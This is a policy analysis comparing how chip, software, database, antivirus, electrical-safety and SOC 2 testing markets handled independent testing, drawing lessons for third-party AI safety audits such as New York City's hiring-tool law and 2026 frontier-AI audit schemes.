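A coverage tool might report that tests have produced 97% of the situations on an engineer's list. SystemVerilog standardizes how engineers define and count those situations, but it has no rule for when a chip is ready to send to the factory. The missing 3% might be harmless combinations of settings, or they might include two parts of the chip trying to access the same memory at once. The company making the chip is usually in a good position to decide, because it knows which is more likely and would pay to fix and remanufacture a faulty chip.

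Leaving the pass mark to the buyer also made agreement easier. Synopsys and Cadence could adopt the same library without deciding whether any customer's chip was good enough, and there was no common pass mark to expose a supplier's tests as weak. AI evaluation tools could become standardized in the same way, with shared test software and record formats. An AI attestation needs more than these, because its readers want to know whether the system is safe enough and can't leave that decision to the company selling it.

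### Coverity's customers and the tool that found too much

Companies that lose money when their products have faults do not always welcome a better tool for finding them. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes lessons from Coverity, which sold static analysis software. This software looks for errors in a program's code without running it. A typical rule it checks is that a program that locks a piece of data must later unlock it. Coverity turned a university research project into a product in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009.

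At one company, version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which found 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone the team's work and that the old version had missed so many errors. The company's code was probably better than before, but the manager's graph showed three times as many errors as the day before the upgrade. Bessey and colleagues explain that managers want the graph to go down because they earn bonuses for improvement.

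Some customers therefore never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade before releasing a product, when finding new errors would have been most useful, and some upgraded but then went back to the old version. Coverity responded by trying to keep the change in reported errors below 5% with each release, which ruled out some promising methods. For years it also left out checks for errors that occur when parts of a program run at the same time. It could find these errors without too much difficulty, but many users could not understand the explanations.

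Customers who want fewer warnings may want fewer false alarms, which waste programmers' time, rather than a more lenient tool. Bessey and colleagues found that people began to ignore their tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. The team aimed for less than 20%, and usually accepted missing some real errors to achieve this. But customers also dismissed real errors that they did not understand, so a supplier that tried to please them had reason to avoid reporting subtle errors as well as false ones.

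Some customers tested Coverity by planting errors in their own code and asking why it had missed them, and many checked whether it would have caught an important past error. These checks gave better evidence than a sales brochure, but they could mislead. A team that had just suffered from one error might reject a tool that missed it, even if the tool found hundreds of others. Comparing tools was also hard because a better tool rarely found everything that a worse one did.

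This is one company's account of its own difficulties, and some customers were eager to find every error. Bessey and colleagues also say that selling became much easier as more programmers came across such tools. Still, their experience weakens the assumption that buyers of private testing tools reliably want rigor. A buyer's company may benefit from learning about a fault while the manager who chose the tool gets the blame.

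AI evaluation tools could easily run into the same problem. If a vendor adds 100 difficult attacks to its test, a customer's unchanged chatbot may fail more often, which could tempt the customer to avoid the upgrade. The vendor could reduce that temptation by reporting results on the old and new attacks separately, so that a manager could see that the chatbot had not become worse.

### Why AI lacks the chip industry's common reference

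The comparison between chips and AI is weakest when testers have to decide what counts as a fault. Chip engineers work from a written specification of what the chip must do for given inputs and how quickly. They can write many of these requirements as properties in PSL or SystemVerilog. If two suppliers' tools give different results on whether an arbiter answered a request in time, engineers can check the rule and count the clock cycles.

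A proof that a chip meets its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Accellera promoted PSL partly because it is hard to state requirements exactly in ordinary language. But chip companies at least had requirements that they could state exactly, so competing tools could check chips against the same requirements.

Coverity's experience shows how arguments arise without a specification. To save customers work, its tool mostly did not ask them to write specifications, and looked for general errors such as misuse of memory. Customers sometimes insisted that a clear error was intentional. One programmer claimed that the C language allowed a program to write just past the end of a list. The language's written standard at least gave a right answer, which was that it does not, but the programmer ended the argument by agreeing to disagree.

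Some requirements for AI systems are just as exact. For example, a few lines of code can check the shoe shop's $100 refund limit. Limits on which files an agent may delete, or where it may send a password, are similar. Vendors could share a format for writing such rules, much as chip companies share PSL, and still compete to find violations.

It is much harder to write an exact rule for whether a chatbot's chemistry answer gives too much help to someone making a weapon. The same paragraph might be harmless to a student and useful to a criminal, and experts may disagree about how much it adds to what textbooks already contain. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how their models should behave, but these leave many such cases to judgment. Two AI judges may mark the same answer differently while both following their instructions correctly, and a shared test library would not settle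 which is right.

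## Benchmark, antivirus, product-safety and security-audit markets

Chip companies test mainly to find their own mistakes. Sellers of databases, antivirus programs, electrical goods and online services also use test results to persuade others to trust their products, so they have more to gain from an easy test. All four markets developed common rules, though in some the rules cover only how testers behave, not the test itself.

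### Inflated speed claims for databases

In the early 1980s, banks and shops began to handle everyday transactions, such as cash machine withdrawals, on computers that updated a database immediately. Vendors competed to show that their systems were the fastest, and many quoted results on TP1, a test that originated inside IBM. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, explains why few people believed the figures. TP1 left out the network and the pauses while customers decided what to do, which made systems look faster than they would be in a bank. It was also poorly defined, and nobody supervised the companies that ran it.

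In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a better test, DebitCredit. It covered the whole system, including the network, and required 95% of transactions to finish in under a second. The more transactions a vendor claimed to handle, the more users and data the test had to include. Vendors also had to publish the full cost of the system, including five years of maintenance.

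Vendors started quoting DebitCredit results, but they often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down. Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, thought the exaggeration got worse. The public test was well designed, but it failed to stop the exaggeration because nobody could prevent a vendor from changing the test and still calling it DebitCredit.

In August 1988 Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). The council released its first test, TPC-A, in November 1989. The test was based on DebitCredit but had a slightly looser time limit, and vendors had to publish their testing data in a full disclosure report.

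Buyers could learn much more because the results included cost as well as speed. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second, at $25,500 for each transaction per second. The highest ever was 3,692, at $4,873 each. The record-holding system was about 111 times as fast as the first, but value for money had improved only about five times, because the price had risen from about $840,000 to roughly $18 million. Shanley adds that even the increase in speed was partly illusory, since early entrants had not tuned their systems and later ones had learned how to do well on the test.

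### How rivals and auditors policed the database tests

Vendors began complaining about each other's results as soon as they could read the reports. These complaints were useful because a rival's engineers knew where to look for tricks, and their employer lost sales if a trick worked. At first the TPC had no procedure for handling complaints, but in 1990 and 1991 it assigned a technical board to investigate them. The full council then voted and removed any result that significantly broke the rules. The TPC also adopted rules for advertisements and has fined companies for major violations.

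In the most serious dispute, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused the database company Oracle in April 1993 of adding a feature called discrete transactions just to inflate its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley thinks it had a point. The council never decided whether the accusation was true, but it banned "benchmark specials," features that mainly exist to raise test scores and have no corresponding use in real work. Oracle chose not to test its feature against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October 1994.

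The council also decided that catching bad results after publication was too late, because the advertisements had already done their damage. From late 1993 it created a group of certified auditors who had to approve each result before a vendor could publish it. The vendor hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the vendor. But competitors can read the full report of a database test and could notice if the auditor was lenient.

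The rules left vendors some room to choose a favorable test. In 1990 the council approved TPC-B, which left out the network and users, over objections that it would produce artificially high speeds and low prices. Companies that sold only servers or database software argued that it was closer to what their customers bought. Their argument was reasonable, but both tests reported results in transactions per second, which could easily confuse a buyer. Running the tests also cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, which must have kept some smaller vendors out.

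AI developers could adopt much of this system by publishing complete records of their tests and letting rivals challenge them. Full disclosure would be harder to copy, because it would reveal test items that evaluators want to keep secret. A ban on benchmark specials would also be hard to enforce, because training a model on questions similar to the test leaves much less obvious evidence than adding special code to a database.

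### Antivirus testers and who pays them

An antivirus test exposes security programs to malicious software and counts how much they block. Testers also try harmless files, since a program that blocked everything would be useless. By 2008, security programs had become more complex and many tests no longer measured them properly. Security Today's *Security Software Industry Takes Steps To Form Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008) reported that more than 40 software specialists and testers met in Bilbao, Spain, to set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to improve the tests. AMTSO includes both testers and the vendors whose products they test.

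Testers earn money in several ways. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian tester, lets vendors enter its public tests for free but may charge them for detailed feedback and for the right to display its logo. It also runs commissioned tests and receives public subsidies, according to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*. Free entry removes one reason to be lenient, but a vendor is unlikely to pay for a logo after a bad result, so AV-Comparatives may still earn more when products do well. The American company NSS Labs sold its comparative reports to readers, including users and vendors, and tested individual products privately for vendors.

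AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a slightly later version of the standard it adopted in May 2018, mainly governs what testers and vendors must tell each other. At least five working days before a public test starts, a tester must announce its plan, including how it will choose samples and score the products. Vendors can ask to check that the tester has set up their product correctly, and they can comment on the results. AMTSO does not prescribe the samples or the pass mark, and it warns that the standard does not assure accurate results.

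Vendors had a large part in writing these rules. Of the 15 people in the working group for the 2019 version, ten worked for security vendors and two for testing companies. An NSS Labs employee had contributed to earlier versions.

### NSS Labs' suit against AMTSO and the vendors

In September 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under US antitrust law. It alleged that vendors had agreed to boycott testers who did not follow the standard, and that some used license terms to stop customers from lending their software for comparative tests. It also argued that advance notice of tests would let vendors prepare their products for the threats used, giving buyers a false impression of safety.

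There was some evidence of pressure on testers to follow AMTSO's standard. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* describes an email that a Symantec employee allegedly sent to AMTSO's members in May 2018. In it, the employee said Symantec would use the standard for all the private tests it commissioned and would not deal with testers who ignored it. NSS Labs said other vendors then announced the same policy.

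AMTSO replied that it had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members and had not boycotted anyone. National Law Review's *DOJ Gets Involved in Antitrust Case Against Symantec and Others* (2019) reports AMTSO's argument that it had three times as many vendors as testers because the industry did too. Symantec attacked NSS Labs' methods and accused it of running public tests on a "pay to play" model. NSS Labs (2019) said vendors paid no fee to take part in its group tests.

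In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Justice Department took no position on whether there had been a conspiracy, but it urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for a legal protection for standards bodies. That protection requires a balance of interests, and the department pointed out that a 70% voting threshold does not produce real consensus if one group has most of the votes.

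The court dismissed the complaint in August 2019 and allowed NSS Labs to correct it. NSS Labs had not shown how much of the market the vendors controlled or how competition had suffered. The standard was voluntary, and ESET had voted against it. The judge ruled on whether the complaint contained enough facts for a case, which doesn't settle whether advance notice makes tests easier to cheat.

NSS Labs filed a new complaint in October but dropped the case on December 3, the day before its reply to another motion to dismiss was due, according to Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019). NSS Labs said AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit" in SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*. AMTSO then asked the court to make NSS Labs pay its legal fees, Law360 reported.

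NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. But former employees said in SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020) that the company had been running out of money well before then, and some thought the lawsuit had been an expensive mistake. The closure therefore shows how risky it can be for a small tester to fight several large vendors in court, but it isn't good evidence that a boycott ruined a strict tester.

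### Whether vendors should know about a test in advance

A vendor that knows the test dates in advance could set its product to flag unfamiliar files more readily for a few weeks. The product would score better than it would with its usual settings, but customers would get more false alarms. NSS Labs compared advance notice to giving students the answers before an exam, which overstates the problem because a test plan describes how the tester will choose the malicious samples but doesn't include them.

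NSS Labs' record also shows why vendors want to check a tester's work. In 2017 it published poor results for CrowdStrike's Falcon. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* notes that NSS Labs had obtained the software through a reseller and kept testing it. In a confidential settlement in May 2019, NSS Labs admitted that the results were incomplete, withdrew them and apologized. An apology made to end a lawsuit is weaker evidence of error than a repeat of the test, but letting CrowdStrike check the set-up beforehand might have avoided the dispute.

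When vendors check their own results, they have an incentive to report only the errors that hurt them. Suppose a tester makes ten mistakes, five that help vendors and five that hurt them. The vendors complain about the five that hurt them and the tester fixes those, so every remaining mistake makes a product look better than it is. The database council largely avoided this problem because it let rivals challenge inflated results. AI developers who review an evaluator's draft for factual errors have the same incentive as the antivirus vendors, so an evaluator should also let someone else look for errors in the developer's favor.

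Test labs can withhold unfavorable results. In its 2019 test of one kind of security software, NSS Labs stopped naming the vendors with low scores. Its chief executive described the approach as "promote, not demote." Companies could no longer learn from the report whether to replace a product they used.

AMTSO's rules can also allow a vendor to leave a test late. AMTSO (2025) describes a test by the company MRG Effitas in which the vendor Trend Micro objected to the choice of product and asked to be left out. The period for disputing results had ended, but MRG Effitas agreed because its rules included an opt-out. AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with its standard. If MRG Effitas had tested the wrong product, removing it was sensible. But an opt-out that vendors can use after seeing their results would let the worst performers drop out.

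A product can appear in an antivirus test without its vendor's cooperation. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight products, only two of them from vendors that had chosen to participate officially. Antivirus testers have this advantage over evaluators of unreleased AI models because anyone can usually buy a security program.

### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

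Builders of the 1893 world's fair in Chicago ran miles of new electrical wiring through halls covered in jute and plaster. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair and brought in William Merrill, an electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring. The next year, Merrill opened a testing laboratory with money from fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers. The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, carried out 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000, or $40 each, according to its authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

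The insurers had a strong interest in accurate tests, because they paid when a faulty product burned down a building. The laboratory's first report concerned asbestos paper that its maker described as fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbent.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) separated financially from the insurers' national association in 1917. Manufacturers now paid for the tests, but they paid whether their products passed or failed, and in that period only about half passed. UL took pride in not consulting for manufacturers whose products had failed. It also gave councils of outside experts the authority to review its findings. Many of these experts came from insurance companies, so people who would suffer from a false pass still had some control over the work.

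UL tested the samples that manufacturers sent in, and its inspectors also visited factories to check the goods made for sale. Otherwise, a manufacturer might submit a specially made product, which AMTSO calls a "golden sample," and then sell a cheaper one. The special version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to the Chatbot Arena ranking was much like a golden sample. An AI evaluator could do the equivalent of a factory visit by checking that the model customers use is the one it tested.

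UL's testing could only protect people from the hazards it chose to test for. Its work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools because the material resisted fire, but asbestos later turned out to cause deadly disease.

### From two named laboratories to a competitive system

By the 1970s, government rules also favored UL. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required independent tests of some workplace equipment and named UL and another laboratory, Factory Mutual, as suitable testers. In 1984 OSHA conceded that it had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly," according to In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath*.

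MET, a smaller laboratory in Baltimore, sued to get into the market. OSHA agreed in 1983 to work on new rules but was slow to finish them, so MET sued again. In December 1987 a judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (1988), removed the two laboratories' names from 23 provisions and let any "nationally recognized testing laboratory" do the work.

To gain recognition, a laboratory has to show OSHA that it can test the relevant equipment and is independent of manufacturers and sellers. It also needs procedures for producing credible reports and handling complaints. OSHA planned to keep monitoring the laboratories and said it might also check products they had approved. Rechecking products would reveal more than inspecting paperwork, because a laboratory with good written procedures can still approve a dangerous heater.

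The new system standardized testers' qualifications while letting laboratories compete for customers. Manufacturers still chose and paid the laboratory, so OSHA had to discourage leniency through supervision. Recognition did not automatically give a new laboratory access to UL's test standards. In the early 2000s, a competitor won a court ruling that made those standards available to other laboratories.

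By then, laboratories from countries including Germany, Japan and Canada offered marks that OSHA accepted as equivalent to UL's. UL had lost its dominance, but that alone doesn't show whether tests became weaker or stricter. To find out, someone would have to buy products with different laboratories' marks, repeat the tests and compare the failure rates.

### Security reports written by accountants

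A company that stores its customers' records with an online service usually can't inspect the service's security, so it often asks for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes the report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The institute introduced SOC 2 in 2011, after companies had been advertising an older report, SAS 70, as proof of good security, even though it was designed to help accountants audit financial statements.

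The criteria are the same for every company, but they are broad. For example, they require a company to control who can access its data without specifying how. One company may give every employee a physical security key while another relies on passwords and codes sent by phone, and both can receive favorable reports. The company also chooses which of its systems the report covers and whether to include subjects other than security, such as privacy.

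This flexibility lets a payroll service and a video website use the same criteria, but it makes their reports hard to compare. A narrow scope can also leave out the greatest danger. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) gives an extreme example from another industry. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. An auditor had checked the factory against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structural soundness.

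In a SOC 2 report, an auditor gives an opinion on a company's security measures. A Type 1 report covers whether the measures were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and it describes the auditor's tests and any failures. Readers who look only for a favorable opinion, or for "SOC 2" on a website, miss most of this information.

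As in AI testing, a smaller sample makes a clean report more likely. Suppose a company promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day but misses that deadline 5% of the time. An auditor who checks 25 departures has about a 28% chance of finding no late closures. If the auditor checks only five, the chance rises to about 77%.

The audited company chooses and pays the accounting firm, and many firms compete for the work. If the company's customers only want to see that a report exists, the company has little reason to pay for the auditor to test a larger sample. Firms that do less work can then charge less and win clients. Software that collects evidence automatically can reduce the cost without weakening the audit, but also makes it easier to produce a tidy file that nobody examines closely. Companies usually share their reports only under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders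 can't readily measure how much price pressure affects quality.

Accounting firms have other accountants review a sample of their work, typically every three years. The firm under review generally selects and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has the same kind of conflict of interest that the firm has with its own clients. Reviewers mostly examine the firm's files. Gujarat's pollution rechecks were stronger because engineers repeated the measurements.

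### Comparing the four markets

The four markets differ most in who can see the evidence behind a result and who has a reason to challenge it.

| Market | Who pays | Openness of method | Who rechecks testers | Penalty for a false pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database benchmarks | The vendor being tested | Rules and full reports are public | Certified auditors before publication, and rivals afterward | Removal of the result; sometimes a fine for the vendor | Comparable speeds and prices, though vendors tune systems for the test |
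| Antivirus tests | Vendors, report buyers and public bodies, depending on the tester | Testers disclose their plans and scoring | AMTSO checks procedures; vendors check their own results | Mainly damage to the tester's reputation | Common procedures, but different tests |
| Electrical products | Insurers and some manufacturers at first; mainly manufacturers since 1917 | Safety standards are available; detailed results are often private | Insurers' experts in the early years; OSHA since 1988 for workplace equipment | Loss of insurers' trust; possible loss of OSHA recognition | Common standards and competing laboratories |
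| SOC 2 reports | The company being audited | Criteria are public; reports are usually confidential | Other accountants | Professional discipline or a lawsuit | A common kind of report, with different security measures and amounts of testing |

The database industry agreed on demanding rules even though vendors paid for their own tests. Publication gave every rival a chance to find false claims, and each vendor wanted to stop the others from exaggerating because buyers had stopped believing anyone. AI developers may have a similar interest if exaggerated safety claims make customers distrust the whole industry, but their rivals would still struggle to challenge a safety report that leaves out the test records.

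A tester's results are not necessarily useful just because vendors don't pay for them. NSS Labs earned money from readers, but vendors still disputed its access to their products and the accuracy of its tests. A tester that takes no money from vendors still needs their software, a fair way to handle disputes and enough income to survive a lawsuit.

Fire insurers were unusually good at interpreting test results because they had technical experts and mistakes cost them money. A typical customer asking for a SOC 2 report has less expertise and may never learn that a breach resulted from something the auditor overlooked. AI buyers are often in a similar position. Full reports would help buyers who employ someone to read them, but many small companies would need a simpler result, backed by a supervisor who rechecks the testers' work.

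### What four histories cannot prove

These four markets attracted attention because they became large, lasted a long time or had public disputes, so they are not a random sample. Groups that failed to agree on a test and disbanded early probably left few documents.

Suppose 40 industries try to create common test rules, and ten succeed. If people write histories of nine of the successes but only three of the failures, a researcher will find that 75% of the 12 histories describe a success, although the true success rate is 25%. Adding more histories would not correct this error if they were also mainly about successful industries.

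Who writes the histories can have a similar effect. Shanley wrote for the TPC, and UL authorized its own history. Both histories are frank about some embarrassing episodes, including the Oracle dispute and asbestos. But Shanley describes the successful database tests in detail and only briefly mentions TPC-S, a failed attempt at another test, so readers learn much more about what the council did before a success than about whether it did the same before a failure.

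The database council introduced public reports, complaints, fines and certified auditors within about five years, so even an accurate history can't show how much each contributed to its success. The council was also measuring speed, which is fairly easy to measure. Public reports may have made the results credible, or vendors may have accepted public reports because speed was easy to check. The same rules could work less well in AI safety, where evaluators still disagree about what to measure.

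The lessons also depend on which industries are studied. Faveri and Auld compared audits of biofuels and data privacy in the European Union with audits of food safety and data privacy in Canada, and they say their accounts are not exhaustive. They focus on issues such as the cost of audits for small businesses and the supply of competent auditors, which are easy to miss in a history of large database companies. A more reliable study would list all the testing bodies founded in a given period, including those that closed, and record their rules before assessing how well they performed.

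## Laws and pilots that create demand for AI audits

Governments can create demand for AI audits by requiring them. New York City was the first to do so, for software that helps employers decide whom to hire. Researchers have since counted and read the audits that employers published.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks how the tool treats applicants of different races and sexes. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

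The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it.

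In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers hiring in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor in the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets that test, so two employers could use identical software and reach opposite conclusions. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

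An employer that posts a low ratio also takes a legal risk, because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Such withholding may explain why nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market score below that.

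### How New York's auditors worked

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners during the law's first months. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing problems and some certified other people's audits. Two said wider consulting paid better than the audit itself. Some thought working closely with a client produced better data and so a better audit, while others thought an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent. A few employers had another internal department do the audit.

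The city's rules also left important choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's data that gave "stellar results," though the auditor would not do so. Another described a client that had no records of applicants' gender and assumed that half were women.

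Getting data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law puts the audit duty on the employer, but the vendor that built the tool usually holds the data, and many vendors were reluctant to share it. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. In principle, a law that puts the duty on the developer avoids this problem.

### What the published audits contained

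Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits, because the city keeps no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three firms had produced 56% of the reports. The law had therefore created a small market within about 16 months, and software to automate the required tests soon followed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe one such program, built by their company, Eticas.

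The law also required every audit to report impact ratios, but auditors calculated them differently. Under the city's definition an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits included at least one that did, mainly because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison.

The data varied even more. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data," which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some of these audits used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to give every group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the real tool scores applicants.

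Even with real records, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group being measured, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but 28% could still have been below 0.8 if these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest.

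As published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. An audit covering two sexes and seven racial categories can report 14 ratios for the combined groups. If each ratio had an independent 5% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such audits would have at least one that did. The later study also covered more audits, so the two samples may differ.

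One auditor announced that tools had "passed," even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm failed a tool. The firm may be lenient, or its clients may be hiding their failures, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the unpublished reports.

### What the city missed

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When they called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

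The city had technical experts in another office but did not consult them. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers on the law, so it has some reason to stress the risk of tougher enforcement, but the gap between 1 problem and 17 is too wide for emphasis to explain.

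Missing audit reports should be easier to spot among frontier AI developers than among New York employers. New York has thousands of employers and no list of which ones need an audit. A state with only a handful of frontier developers would almost certainly notice if a report was missing, though it might not notice if one was poor.

### Six newer schemes

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and audits start in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations.

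Connecticut chose a voluntary pilot. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. It grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the IVOs.

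The newest commitment is not backed by law. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who writes the criteria | Who checks the auditor | What a pass earns | Status |
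|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The state, though developers write their own safety frameworks | No licensing body; the state receives a redacted report | Compliance with the law | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer | The state sets safety outcomes | The state approves the IVOs | Help in court, short of full protection | Became law in spring 2026 |
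| FRONTIER Act | Typically the developer, from licensed IVOs | The federal center, under the June draft | The same center, under the June draft | Compliance with the law | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Many companies assess themselves; others pay an approved body | EU law and European standards | National authorities | Permission to sell in the EU | Taking effect in stages since 2025 |
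| UK assurance roadmap | Whoever chooses to buy an assessment | Not settled | Certification of individual testers comes first | No special legal benefit | Published in 2025; no duty to buy |
| White House commitment | The developer | Companies set their own internal standards | Nobody, under the published deadlines | No stated legal benefit | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

These schemes can increase the number of audits, but they all let developers choose their own auditors, so a developer can look for a lenient one.

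Under the White House deadlines, the companies must hire auditors by the end of December but have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. An auditor hired on time could therefore have nothing definite to check for a month. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract for a report that is years away.

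The EU's AI Act often requires no outside audit. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, can generally check its own compliance. Approved outside bodies, called notified bodies, assess some other products, including certain medical devices. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, and a voluntary code also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions.

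### What an Illinois audit will check

Under the Illinois law, an auditor will report whether a developer has substantially complied. Much of the law requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer decides what to promise in the framework, including the level of dangerous ability that would require action.

Suppose developer A promises extra safeguards if its model raises amateurs' success rate at a weapons-related task by 10 percentage points, and developer B promises them at 30 points. Both models raise it by 20 points, and neither company adds safeguards. An auditor would have to report that A broke its promise and B did not. Such an audit is useful because it can expose a company that skips its own tests, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, and a clean report doesn't show that the model is safe.

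The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the signed law, sets stricter rules on independence than New York City does. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

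Auditors must also describe their methods, list who did the work and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and give a general explanation of each redaction. These duties make it much harder to hide an unfavorable report than it was in New York City. But that version doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

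The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Such standards exist for financial audits but not yet for audits of frontier AI. Illinois developers will choose their own auditors, and the first few firms they hire may set the standards by example.

Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A level 2 audit, on Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels, would cost at least $1 million, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be less than the price of a level 2 audit. The first fine would be under 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, and each later fine would be under 0.6%. Bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine does.

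### California's missing standards and missing auditors

Illinois required audits before anyone had agreed how to do them, but California has repeatedly stopped short of requiring them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a July 1 hearing, lists several bills that required independent AI audits in earlier versions. Two of them, SB 53 on frontier developers and SB 243 on companion chatbots, became law after losing their audit clauses. At the time of the hearing, California had enacted no law requiring an independent audit of an AI system.

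Industry groups gave part of the reason in a letter opposing another bill, AB 1405, which its author planned to change so that it would create a public register of AI auditors. They called the AI auditing business "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct and enough resources for complex audits. New York City's experience supports their point, but few firms will train auditors or develop procedures for customers who have no reason to buy. If lawmakers wait for the profession to mature before requiring audits, it may never mature and they may never require them.

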